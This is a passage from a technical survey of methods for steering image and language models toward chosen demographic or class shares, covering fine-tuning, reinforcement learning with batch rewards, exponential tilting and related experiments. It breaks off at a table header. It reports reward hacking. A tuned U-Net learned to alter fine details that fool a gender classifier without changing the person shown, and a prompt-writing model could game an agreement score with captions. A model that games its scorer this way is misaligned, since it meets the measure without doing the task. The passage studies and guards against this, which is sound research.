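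Of the parts tuned alone, the U-Net had the best measurements, with the lowest gender score and pictures that hardly differed from the originals. But skin texture was sometimes visibly worse, and in some pictures the classifier reported one gender while the lead author saw the other. Tuning had trained the U-Net to change details that affect the classifier without changing who appears in the picture.

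The high similarity may be a symptom of this. Changing a person's apparent gender in a picture requires a visible change to the face, so an improved gender score is suspect when the pictures stay almost the same. The scores from the separate test classifier did not reveal the problem. Two classifiers trained for the same task may rely on similar details, so a trick that works on one can work on the other. Shen and colleagues don't report how many pictures had the wrong apparent gender, so the true shares of the tuned U-Net are unknown.

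They recommend tuning the prompt or the text encoder first. This leaves the U-Net unmodified, so training can change only the instructions it receives. Those instructions mostly affect larger features, such as the shape of a face or the hair, which makes it harder for training to produce the fine details that mislead a classifier.

### Newer image models

For years, there was little evidence from models other than Stable Diffusion. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists Stable Diffusion as a test model for every fairness paper it covers, and only two also tested another model. In 2026 two groups fine-tuned newer models with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the finished pictures, so no gradient has to pass through the denoising steps.

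Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium towards equal shares of gender, age and race. Their fairness index runs from 0 to 1 and covers both neutral prompts and loaded ones such as "a professional person". Their method raised it from 0.521 to 0.677. Ordinary further training on a dataset of labelled faces raised it to 0.619, but with clearly worse image-quality scores.

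To check for exploitation, they compared the training reward with the fairness index and found that the two rose together. This is weak evidence against exploitation, because the index appears to use the same classifiers as the reward. Both would also have risen if the model had learned to exploit the classifiers' errors.

In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) ran a better check. They used CLIP for the reward and tested the result with two other classifiers: the general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and a face classifier trained on FairFace. The table shows scores for five perceived racial groups, pooled over 200 occupations. A score of 1 means equal shares.

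| Classifier | SD 3.5 Medium, original | SD 3.5 Medium, tuned | FLUX.1-dev, original | FLUX.1-dev, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used for the reward) | 0.423 | 0.659 | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.286 | 0.644 | 0.117 | 0.287 |
| FairFace | 0.494 | 0.771 | 0.387 | 0.581 |

The two outside classifiers show gains at least as large as those measured by CLIP, so it is unlikely that the model merely learned to raise its CLIP score. The reward compares pictures in small sets, and Onoda and colleagues used sets of five for their main results. With larger sets, they saw a first sign of trouble, as the CLIP score kept rising while the other two classifiers' scores levelled off. No people judged the pictures, so an error shared by all three classifiers would go unnoticed.

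The smaller gains on FLUX.1-dev may be due to the smaller training budget, since each training step on Stable Diffusion 3.5 used eight times as many pictures. The choice of training prompts also mattered for FLUX.1-dev. Its pictures lean towards one gender for neutral prompts about a person and towards the other for occupations. Tuning on occupations improved the gender balance for occupations, but tuning on the neutral prompts did not. The model may have learned to shift all its pictures towards one gender instead of learning an even mixture, much as Hou and colleagues' fixed token seemed to have learned to add men.

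Reinforcement learning can only reward a class that the model already produces sometimes, as Onoda and colleagues acknowledge. Shen and colleagues use a gradient that can move an image towards a class that has never appeared. But because this gradient passes through the classifier, it also shows exactly which pixels would change the classifier's output, which probably makes the classifier easier to exploit.

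### Reference populations and cheaper training

Shen and colleagues state the target as a list of shares. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a reference set of pictures or statistics. The method searches for the group, such as old white men, whose share in the generated pictures differs most from its share in the reference set. It then tunes the model to reduce that difference.

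Correcting only the worst group at each step failed because progress on gender could be lost when training moved on to race. The method therefore stores recent pictures and recently neglected groups and trains on all of them together. The stored pictures also provide a larger sample than one training step could generate. Jung and colleagues otherwise reuse the adjusted gradient and the CLIP and DINO losses.

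For a small set of professions, including nurse and taxi driver, fine-tuning reduced a measure of the worst difference in gender, age and race from 1.89 to 0.25. ITI-GEN reached 0.44, and its pictures matched the prompts slightly less well. Methods that corrected only gender stayed at 1.32 or above, which again shows that correcting one attribute does little for the others.

*LightFair* (2025) avoids computing the gradient through the denoising steps. It starts from distances between CLIP embeddings. The prompt for "CEO" lies closer to the average picture of a male CEO than to that of a female CEO, while the prompt for "nurse" lies closer to the average picture of a female nurse. Across 80 occupations, those with a larger difference between the two distances tended to have a larger gender gap in the generated pictures.

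*LightFair* tunes the text encoder until the prompt is equally far from the average picture of each class. It uses the tuned encoder only in the later denoising steps, to protect image quality. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reports better results than earlier methods with a quarter as much training. But equal distances correspond to equal shares only under certain assumptions, and the loss contains no term for a target such as 70/30.

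Fine-tuning towards chosen shares also works for text. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained language models to match either real-world statistics or equal shares of attributes such as gender. Asking for the target shares in the prompt generally failed. Direct preference optimisation failed badly. This standard method trains a model to favour the better of two answers, which pushes it towards a single best response.

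### The cost of changing the target

Each fine-tuned model is trained towards one set of shares. In *FairFlow*, Chen and colleagues object that a company with several targets would have to train and maintain a separate version of the model for each, and that every new round of training could damage the model's other abilities. LoRA adapters partly answer this objection because they take up little space, but changing the target from 50/50 to 75/25 still requires another training run.

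One compromise is to train an adapter for each class instead of each mixture. *Enhancing Fairness in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Self-Discovering Latent Directions* (2024) describes such a method, also called FairGen but distinct from the one by Kang and colleagues. For each picture, a program draws a class from the target distribution and switches on the matching adapter. The operator can change the shares without retraining, but the model itself no longer produces the mixture.

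The minimum-cost assignment can also be computed during generation instead of training. In *Debias Anything*, d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) train a small network once per image model to predict what a half-finished picture will show. The operator describes the classes in words and sets a quota for each. With quotas of two women and two men, the method would steer pictures A and B from the earlier example towards "female" and C and D towards "male", recomputing the assignment at every denoising step. A new target requires no further training, but the pictures in a batch again depend on one another.

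## Finding the smallest change to a model that meets the target

Fine-tuning can make a model's outputs match target shares, but many different models can meet the same target. Suppose a language model writes children's stories about lawyers, and 18% of the lawyers are women. A version that tells one fixed story about a woman half of the time could meet a 50% target, and so could a version that keeps all the variety of the original. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, choose the model closest to the original in KL divergence among those that meet the target. Khalifa and colleagues had already applied the same rule to language models in 2020.

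### What the closest model looks like

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and p′(x) the probability under the changed model. The divergence is

KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(x) · ln(p′(x) / p(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the models are identical, and natural logarithms give it in units called nats.

The divergence has two parts. One depends on how far the class shares have moved, and the other on how much the outputs within each class have changed. The target fixes the first part, and the second is zero if the relative probabilities within each class don't change. The closest model therefore multiplies the probability of every story about a female lawyer by 0.50/0.18 (about 2.8) and the probability of every other story by 0.50/0.82 (about 0.61).

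The general form of this solution is

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(α · h(x))

Here h(x) is 1 if the output has the attribute and 0 if it does not, α sets the strength of the change, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. This is called an exponential tilt. With several attributes, the exponent is a sum with a separate α for each. For one attribute with source share p₁ and target share q₁,

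α = ln( q₁(1 − p₁) / ((1 − q₁)p₁) )

Raising the share of women from 18% to 50% requires α = ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.52. The divergence from the original model is then 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.18) + 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.82), or about 0.26 nats, which is the smallest possible for any model with 50% women.

Khalifa and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the extra cost of any other solution. If a model c meets the target exactly, then

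KL(c ‖ p) = KL(c ‖ p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The version with the fixed story about Lily would pay the same 0.26 nats, plus its own large distance from the tilted model.

The rule keeps the original model's flaws along with its variety. If the female lawyers in the original stories mostly comfort people while the men win cases, that pattern remains after the tilt. Attributes outside the target can also shift. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men are young, raising the share of women from 18% to 50% raises the share of young lawyers from 57% to 70%. An operator who wants age to stay the same has to add it as a second constraint.

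### How a reward for single outputs can reach a share

Training that only maximises the average score of individual outputs cannot produce a mixture, but adding a KL penalty makes this possible. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) states the standard result that maximising the expected reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model's distribution p gives the distribution p(x) · exp(r(x)/λ), after rescaling. This is called an exponential tilt. For example, if about 18% of the original model's stories are about women and λ = 1, a reward of 1.52 for each story about a woman and 0 for every other story gives an optimum of 50% women.

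| Share of women | Expected reward | Smallest possible KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.52 | 1.71 | −0.20 |

The reward still follows a straight line, but the divergence rises faster and faster, so the total peaks in the middle.

This works only if someone has chosen the reward to fit the source distribution. The score for one story doesn't depend on the other stories, but the number 1.52 does depend on the original share of 18%. On other prompts, the same reward gives other results:

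| Original share of women | Share with α = 1.52 | α needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 2.94 |
| 18% | 50% | 1.52 |
| 40% | 75% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 82% | 0 |

A prompt that starts at 40% women, ten points below the target, ends up at 75%. A prompt that was already balanced ends up as skewed toward women as the lawyers were toward men. A single bonus for women across all occupations would therefore be a poor way to reach 50% in each.

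A reward for something other than the shares can also change them. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) gives an example with two equally common clusters of points, one more spread out than the other. The reward only measures how close a point is to the line through both centres. The tilt still moves weight to the tighter cluster, because more of its points already score well. With variances of 1 and 4 and a reward strength of 1, the paper's formula turns the even split into 61/39. A reward for sharpness could similarly raise the share of men in an image model's output if its pictures of men were slightly sharper on average.

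Their remedy penalizes changes heavily in the early steps of generation, when the picture's class is still open, and lightly in the later steps, when only details remain. In a test on handwritten digits, the aim was to make the digits brighter without producing more eights, which use more ink. The method gave a better trade-off between reward and balance among the digits than a constant penalty did.

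### Two ways to train towards the tilt

The formula gives the probabilities the new model should have, but the operator still needs a model that samples from them. Smith and colleagues offer two methods for training one, CGM-reward and CGM-relax (CGM is short for "calibrating generative models").

CGM-reward calculates α first:

1. Draw N outputs from the original model and classify them.
2. Find the α for which these outputs would meet the target if each had the weight exp(α · h(x)).
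3. Fine-tune the model with α · h(x) as the reward and a KL penalty.

The last step is ordinary reward training. The estimate of α from N samples has a standard error of about 1/√(N · p₁(1 − p₁)), so it is least reliable for rare classes. With a source share of 18%, 100 stories give a standard error of about 0.26, enough to move the final share by six percentage points. With 2,048 stories, the shift would be a little over one point.

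CGM-relax doesn't need α. It minimises

(share − target)² + λ · KL(p′ ‖ p)

where the first term is the familiar penalty on the shares. Its optimum is also an exponential tilt, but a slightly weaker one, because the model gives up some accuracy to stay close to the original. For the lawyers, the optimum is 26% women at λ = 1, 44% at λ = 0.1 and 49% at λ = 0.01. Smaller values come closer to the target, but they also give training less reason to stay near the original, so an operator has to try several.

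The first term also needs a correction for small batches. Training can only estimate the share from a batch of M outputs, and chance variation adds share · (1 − share)/M to the squared difference on average. This extra amount is largest for an even mixture and zero when all outputs belong to the same class, so without a correction the loss would push the model towards mixtures that are too uneven. With a 10% target, the average penalty would be lowest at 4.3% for batches of eight and at zero for batches of four, where training would remove the class. Smith and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the chance variation, f(1 − f)/(M − 1), where f is the share in the batch. The corrected squared difference is right on average for any batch size above one.

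Unlike the fine-tuning method of Shen and colleagues, neither method needs a gradient from the classifier. Any program that returns a label will work, but training gets no information about which pixels would change the label. Both methods do need the probability that the model assigns to its own output. Language models provide it directly. For a diffusion model, Smith and colleagues use the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps.

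### Why many constraints defeat CGM-reward

Step 2 of CGM-reward works only if some weighting of the sampled outputs meets all the targets at once. With one attribute, such a weighting exists as long as the sample contains both classes, but it becomes unlikely to exist when there are many attributes. Smith and colleagues simulated k independent yes/no attributes, each with a source share of 50% and a target of 80%. Above about 30 attributes, a suitable α usually did not exist, even with 100,000 samples.

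For the weighted outputs to show 80% of the attributes on average, at least one output in the sample must show at least that many. With 50 attributes, only about one output in 84,000 shows 40 or more. A sample of 100,000 would contain one or two such outputs, and weighting them more heavily would still have to bring the shares of all 50 attributes to their target levels at once.

CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 attributes, because it doesn't have to find α in advance and draws new outputs from the model as the model changes. It did better than CGM-reward even when CGM-reward was given the exact α, so errors in estimating α weren't CGM-reward's only problem. But CGM-relax moved the model further from the original than necessary, and the excess grew with the number of attributes. In a test on protein design, Smith and colleagues had to cut the number of constraints from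 99 to 15 before CGM-reward could start. They still recommend trying CGM-reward first when computing power is limited, since it avoids the search for a good λ.

### Adjusting α during training

Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, neither calculate α in advance nor replace the target with a penalty. Their primal-dual method looks for the closest model whose average rewards reach chosen thresholds. It trains the model for the current α, measures the results, and then updates

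α ← max(0, α + η · (threshold − measured average))

where η is a step size. If women are still below 50%, the reward for women grows. A threshold is enough to express a share here, because the closest model with "at least 50%" has exactly 50% when the original has less.

Khalafi and colleagues argue that thresholds are easier to set than weights. This is convincing when the target is a share, because "50% women" has an obvious meaning and λ = 0.01 does not. Their group's *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) had used a similar procedure with whole distributions as constraints. In simulations, Smith and colleagues found that a generalised version of the primal-dual method performed about as well as CGM-relax but has one more setting to tune.

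Each update of α changes the distribution the model has to learn, so training is either slow or lags behind the updates. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids this by training one network for a whole range of α. During generation, the samples in a batch share one α, which rises or falls at every denoising step until the batch meets the constraint on average. This resembles batch guidance, but the paper tests it on wireless networks, investment portfolios and simple mixtures of points, not pictures of people.

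### Animals in an image model

For images, Smith and colleagues used TarFlow, a model that turns noise into a picture through reversible steps and can therefore calculate the picture's exact probability. It takes a class label instead of a text prompt. Given the label "wildlife", it produced six kinds of animal in very uneven shares. Smith and colleagues set a target of equal shares and used a GPT model to label the pictures. The table shows the shares for the best CGM-relax run.

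| | Lion | Tiger | Wolf | Fox | Leopard | Cheetah | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 12.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 27.0% | 17.5% | almost none |
| After CGM-relax | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 16.7% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Target | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. The shares of wolves and foxes rose most of the way to equal, but tigers, which were already too rare, became rarer. CGM-reward hardly changed the model.

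The pictures also got worse. FID rose from 15.9 to 21.0, although Smith and colleagues had reweighted the comparison photos to equal shares so that the new mixture would not by itself raise FID. About 8% of the pictures showed cats, dogs or other things outside the six classes, and some blended several animals. The reported distance seems to exclude these pictures. If they count as a seventh class with a target of zero, the shares in the table give a distance of about 0.15.

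An exact tilt would not have created the off-class pictures, since it only changes how often existing outputs appear. The constraints may have contributed, because they covered only five of the six animals. The cheetah's share seemed to follow from the other five, so it was left unconstrained. A dog therefore counted the same as a cheetah, and only the KL term discouraged the model from replacing one with the other. Cheetahs and off-class pictures together made up 19% of the output, close to the 16.7% left for cheetahs.

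The experiment took 50 training steps and three hours on one graphics card. It shows that the method can work on large images, but Smith and colleagues did not test it on a text-to-image model or on pictures of people.

### Professions in children's stories

The example about lawyers comes from another of their experiments. They asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with nine billion parameters, for short stories that begin "Once upon a time there was a" followed by a profession. Only 18% of the lawyers in the stories were women, compared with 41% of US attorneys in 2024. When the prompt also asked for male and female characters with equal probability, the imbalance across professions shrank, but much of it remained.

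Smith and colleagues then trained one LoRA adapter for eight professions, with a separate target of 50% women and 50% men for each. Every training step used 64 stories per profession. A simple program determined the character's gender from a pronoun at the start of the second sentence or, if there was none, from a title or first name in the first sentence. It scored each story +1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if it found no evidence, so the target for each profession was an average score of zero.

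A model could meet that target by writing only about characters of unknown gender. The final evaluation measured imbalance as the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by their sum, which this strategy would not improve. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance by up to 94%. Khalifa and colleagues' method reduced it by about 81%, and CGM-reward reduced it slightly more at the same distance from the original model. CGM-relax had to move further from the original for its larger reduction, but its probabilities still changed by less than 0.01 nats per token on average. The published stories from after training read much like those from before.

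Khalifa and colleagues aim for the same tilted distribution as CGM-reward but measure the distance to it in the other direction, using KL(p* ‖ p′) instead of KL(p′ ‖ p*). Their own tests used a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies, of which 7.4% were about women. Training towards 50% raised this to about 36%. They also set targets for four professions at once. Business and sports, which had to become rarer, ended within two percentage points of their 10% targets. Art and science, which had to become more common, ended much further from their 40% targets, with art rising from about 10% to 32% and science from 1.5% to 20%.

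These shortfalls are typical when a model is trained to match a formula. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) trained a molecule generator to follow a range of tilts, but the generator got only about halfway to the exact ones. An operator should therefore measure the shares after training, even if α is correct.

### Professions the training did not include

A developer can't train on every job that users might mention. Smith and colleagues therefore tested their adapter on six other professions. Its outputs became significantly more balanced for four of them and less balanced for two.

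The table of starting shares suggests that the failures may have occurred because the adapter partly learned to favour women in stories about any profession. That would improve the balance where men dominated and worsen it where the shares were already even or women were in the majority. Smith and colleagues did not test this explanation. Two failures in six are too many for a developer to assume that balance on the training professions carries over to other professions.

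### Rare classes

Raising the share of a rare class requires a large change to the model, and training has few examples of the class to learn from. Moving a share from 18% to 50% requires a change of 0.26 nats, while moving it from 0.1% to 80% requires about 5. Smith and colleagues tested the second case on a toy diffusion model that generates single numbers in two clusters, using batches of 100. Only about one batch in ten contains the rare class at the start, yet both methods came close to the 80% target. They probably succeeded because later batches contain more examples as the class becomes more common.

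Below 0.1%, the result of CGM-relax depended on luck. Some runs drew enough rare examples and nearly reached the ideal solution, while others never moved away from the original model. CGM-reward did not move at all.

In a second test, the target was half the rare class's original share. Training has no such help here, because examples of the class become scarcer as the model approaches the target. The methods removed 80% to 90% of the error when the class started at 1%, but only about half when it started at 0.1%. Smith and colleagues expect larger batches to help with rarer classes.

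No batch size helps if the model never produces the class, because the tilt multiplies a probability of zero.

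## Rewards computed on a batch of outputs

Since 2024, researchers have also trained text-to-image models on batch-level scores, using reinforcement learning. It treats each denoising step as a decision. Given the prompt, the step number and a noisy picture, the model makes a random draw that yields a slightly cleaner picture. The reward r comes only after the last step, and training changes the parameters in the direction

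average of r · Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where the sum runs over the steps and p is the probability the model gave to the draw it made. This makes every step of a well-rewarded run more likely. Training usually subtracts the average reward first, so that the steps of below-average runs become less likely. The reward can be any number a program computes, including one that depends on counts.

### One reward for 16 pictures

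In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion 2 to show a more even range of skin tones. For training prompts, they had a captioning model describe pictures of people from Pinterest and removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity. Each round used 128 prompts and 16 pictures per prompt. A classifier sorted the pictures into four skin-tone classes, and each set of 16 received the reward

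R = −√( Σ (n_i/16 − 1/4)² )

where n_i is the number of pictures in class i. The reward is 0 when each class has four pictures and about −0.87 when all 16 fall into one class.

Suppose the counts are 10, 4, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.625, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so they differ from 0.25 by 0.375, 0, −0.1875 and −0.1875. The squares of these differences add up to 0.211, and the square root is 0.46. Replacing 1/4 with a target share q_i for each class would adapt the reward to any other target, but Zhang and colleagues used only equal shares.

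### Which pictures earned the reward

All 16 pictures receive the same −0.46, although the ten in the largest class caused the imbalance and the two in the smallest classes reduced it. If the average reward in that round is −0.55, this batch is better than average, so training makes all 16 pictures more likely, including the ten from the class that is already too common.

The method still works on average, because pictures from rare classes appear more often in well-balanced sets and so get higher rewards. But each picture's reward also depends on 15 other random pictures, and it takes many batches for that noise to average out.

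A leave-one-out reward gives each picture the difference between the reward for all 16 and the reward for the other 15. In the example, this is −0.02 for each of the ten pictures, +0.03 for each of the four, and +0.06 for each of the two single pictures. The direction of training stays the same on average, because the reward for the other 15 doesn't depend on the picture left out. A single batch is then enough to show which pictures helped.

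### What human preference and skin-tone training did to each other

With the shared reward, the average distance from equal shares fell from 0.556 to 0.453 on 100 occupations that were not training prompts, and from 0.576 to 0.498 on 200 descriptions of people with random objects. The occupation result is still close to the distance of the 10, 4, 1, 1 batch. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.20 in batches of 16 by chance alone, so most of the imbalance remained. A simpler method, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own best-scoring pictures, did almost as well on the occupations, reaching 0.464.

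Zhang and colleagues also trained models on two rewards that score each picture separately. One was ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, and the other measured whether the picture contained all the objects in the prompt. The table shows averages over several test sets, so its distances differ slightly from those above.

| Training reward | Preference score | Object score | Distance from equal skin-tone shares |
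|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Human preference | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Objects | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin tone | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on human preference alone made the skin tones less even, and training on skin tone alone cut the preference score by two thirds. Joint training, which took a step for each reward in turn, kept 84% of the gain in preference, 77% of the gain in skin tone and 66% of the gain in objects that the separate models achieved. A developer who already plans to train on preferences therefore has a good reason to include the batch reward in the same run.

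### How preference training removes variety

The best model under a single-picture reward produces only the best-scoring kind of picture. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how training gets there. If w_k is the share of one kind of picture and r_k its average reward, then

dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − average reward)

Every kind of output that scores above the average becomes more common, which raises the average and leaves fewer kinds above it. With rewards of 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, an even split becomes 90/10 after about 11 units of training time and 99/1 after about 23. With a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same shift would take ten times as long.

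The loss of variety affects much more than skin tone. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it on FLUX.1-dev with 3,200 prompts that specified different faces, styles, layouts or tones. After training on a preference score with Flow-GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044 and tonal variety from 0.408 to 0.168. Faces also became more alike, even though the prompts described different people.

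These prompts stated what was wanted, so the model had become worse at following requests for variety as well as less varied by default. That could also weaken methods that write a randomly drawn class into the prompt. Chen and colleagues propose correcting the preference score by learning a direction in its text embedding that offsets its bias towards glossy pictures. With this correction, style coverage rose to 0.253, above the original model's. The corrected score is still computed on one picture at a time, so it cannot keep the outputs at a chosen mixture.

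### Higher rewards for rarer pictures

Three recent methods give each picture its own reward, which depends on how many similar pictures the batch contains. All three build on GRPO, which generates a group of outputs for one prompt and compares each output's reward with those of the others.

In *HoloFair*, Chen and colleagues count the pictures in each attribute class. If a class contains n_k of the N pictures, each picture in it gets a reward of log((N − n_k)/n_k) minus the average of this value over the classes. When all classes have equal counts, every picture gets a reward of zero.

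Liu and colleagues use a model of human visual similarity to measure how much each pair of pictures differs, and an algorithm then groups similar pictures into clusters. This method needs no list of classes, so a cluster could correspond to a camera angle or a drawing style as easily as to a gender. Each picture's reward is its quality score plus 0.7 times √(N/n_k), where n_k is the size of its cluster.

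Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, avoid clusters as well. They turn each output into a list of numbers, y_i, and divide its reward by the local density

ρ_i = Σ exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖² / 2h²)

The sum runs over the whole group, including output i itself. An identical output adds 1 to the density and a very different one adds almost nothing, so ρ_i is roughly the number of outputs that resemble output i. The width h determines how close two outputs have to be to count as similar.

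The table's values for the batch with counts 10, 4, 1 and 1 are calculated assuming that clusters and dense regions coincide with the four classes and that every picture has a quality of 1.

| Reward | Each of the 10 | Each of the 4 | Each single picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class counts (*HoloFair*) | −2.01 | −0.40 | 1.21 |
| Cluster bonus, before weighting (*DiverseGRPO*) | 1.26 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
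| Quality divided by density | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Training subtracts an average from the rewards, so the differences between rewards in a row matter more than their sizes. In the last row, the average over the 16 pictures is 0.25. The class with four pictures already has its equal share, and training doesn't push that share up or down.

The methods also differ in how they weigh quality against rarity. With quality scores of 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, the cluster bonus would settle at about 60% men if the clusters matched gender. Density scaling makes shares proportional to the rewards, here 57% men, because a class with share p_i supplies a fraction p_i of the pictures, each with reward r_i/p_i, so its total weight is r_i however common it is.

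This property could be used to set unequal targets. If the reward for each class were its target share q_i divided by its share of the batch, training would settle at q without the estimate of the source distribution that a fixed reward with a KL penalty requires. Shekhawat and colleagues did not test targets for attributes of people. They measure density in a space of image features, where a class with more varied images fills a larger region and would get a larger share.

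In a navigation task with four equally rewarded destinations, ordinary GRPO sent every run to the same one. Density scaling sent between 23.6% and 25.8% of runs to each, which was closer to an equal split than a more specialised method achieved.

For pictures, they left Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged and trained a small language model to rewrite prompts. One reward required only that a picture reach a minimum agreement with the original prompt. With this reward, density scaling roughly doubled the effective number of different pictures per prompt compared with ordinary GRPO, from 9.5 to 20.1, but agreement fell from 0.26 to 0.22, close to the minimum of 0.20. Sampling in proportion to reward should have this effect here, because a barely relevant picture gets the same reward as a good one. A reward that also included visual appeal gave a smaller gain, from 8.8 to 13.0, without lowering agreement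 below that of ordinary GRPO. The choice of width h matters, since the effective number was 19.8 at a width of 25 but only 12.1 at a width of 30.

Liu and colleagues combined their bonus with a change to the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model. The first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the variety they measured, but the usual penalty is weakest there. They therefore constrained the first four steps strongly and left the rest unconstrained, much as Beyler and Bach did. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method produced pictures that differed 19% more for the same prompt than ordinary GRPO did, with a slightly higher preference score. Ordinary GRPO was run without a KL penalty, so the comparison favours the new method. Neither this paper nor the one on density scaling measured what share of pictures had any given attribute.

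### One strong example of every class

Onoda and colleagues reward a set of pictures for containing a good example of each class on a list. Their max@K reward takes the highest score among k pictures for each class and adds these maxima. In the simplest case, the top-scoring picture for a class gets credit equal to its lead over the runner-up. If three pictures score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for "Black", the first gets a credit of 0.3 and the others get nothing for that class, although they may earn credit for another. Adding each picture's scores across classes before taking the maximum would not work, because those scores always sum to one, so every picture would get the same total.

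A batch can cover every class without having equal shares. A batch of 16 with counts 13, 1, 1 and 1 covers all four classes, as does one with counts 4, 4, 4 and 4, so a reward for coverage alone gives both the highest score. But the first batch's distance from equal shares is 0.65, which is worse than that of the original Stable Diffusion 2 on occupations. A batch with counts 6, 5, 5 and 0 misses a class, but its distance is only 0.29.

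Max@K can still lead to equal shares because training averages the reward over many small random sets. A class with share q_i appears in a set of k pictures with probability 1 − (1 − q_i)^k, so the expected number of classes covered is

Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^k]

For k above 1, the expected number of classes covered in a set of k outputs is highest when all classes have equal shares. In sets of four, a model with long-run shares of 13/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16 would cover 1.68 classes on average, compared with 2.73 for a balanced model. In sets of 50, the averages are 3.88 and 4.00 respectively, so the reward barely favours equal shares. Onoda and colleagues set k to the number of classes in their main experiments.

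Giving the classes different weights can produce unequal shares, but the shares don't always match the weights. With two classes and sets of two pictures, weights of 70 and 30 lead to a 70/30 split. In sets of five, the same weights lead to about 55/45, and a 70/30 split requires one weight to be about 30 times the other. Onoda and colleagues allow unequal weights, but their main experiments used equal ones.

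They also compared three credit rules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the same prompts, number of pictures and reward model. Max@K raised the FairFace score for racial balance from 0.494 to 0.771, while scoring each picture alone raised it to 0.521 and a count-based rule like the one in *HoloFair* raised it to 0.561. Counting may do worse than max@K because it ignores partial evidence for a rare class. A picture with a score of 0.4 for "Indian" and 0.6 for "White" counts only as White, whereas max@K can reward the 0.4. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because a count-based rule with partial scores did not close it.

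These pooled scores don't show differences between the 200 occupations. A balanced model would show all five groups in 86% of batches of 16. The original model showed all five for 9% of occupations, and the trained model for 19%. Max@K made the pool much more even, but the batches for most occupations still lacked at least one group.

### Planning the whole set at once

Image models generate the pictures in a batch independently, so they can't compensate for a man in one picture by showing a woman in the next. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write all the prompts for a set in one response. The image model stays unchanged, so the method also works with hosted generators. The user names what should vary, such as dog breed, camera angle or people's ethnicity.

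The reward is the effective number of pictures that differ in the named respect, minus penalties for overlong prompts, poor agreement with the original prompt and low preference scores. Training compares eight sets of four prompts for the same request. Every picture starts from the same noise, so that differences in reward come from the wording. The shared reward still doesn't identify which of the four prompts helped, but the model can take the earlier prompts into account when it writes each new one, so it can learn to plan a varied set.

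The penalty for low preference scores is meant to stop a language model from raising the agreement score by asking for the original prompt to appear as a caption inside the picture. With all the penalties in place, the sets varied 2.3 times as much as ordinary sets in the requested respect, averaged over four image models, and agreement with the prompt fell by less than 2%. Human raters found them more varied than each competing method's sets in 64% to 96% of paired comparisons. A user still can't ask for a 70/30 split, because the reward is highest when all the pictures differ.

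### A minimum quality for every picture

When a diversity reward is added to a quality reward, a batch can score higher by including a bad picture that looks very different from the others, which users may not want. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately requires every picture to reach a quality floor and the batch to reach a minimum diversity. Raising the floor leaves fewer acceptable pictures to choose from, so the maximum diversity can only stay the same or fall. The best possible combinations of quality floor and diversity form a frontier.

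Rejecting every batch that fails would be slow. If half of all pictures reach the floor, only one in 16 batches of four passes, even before any check on diversity. SatisDive instead adjusts the pictures during generation, without any training. It mainly improves the quality of pictures that score well below the best one in the batch, and mainly increases the differences among the others. Late in the process, it replaces a picture that is unlikely to improve with a copy of a better one, and the remaining random steps make the two diverge.

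The table compares SatisDive on FLUX.1-dev with DAS, which steers pictures towards higher rewards, and NegToMe, which pushes them apart. The quality score comes from a preference model.

| Method | Lowest quality in a batch of four | Diversity |
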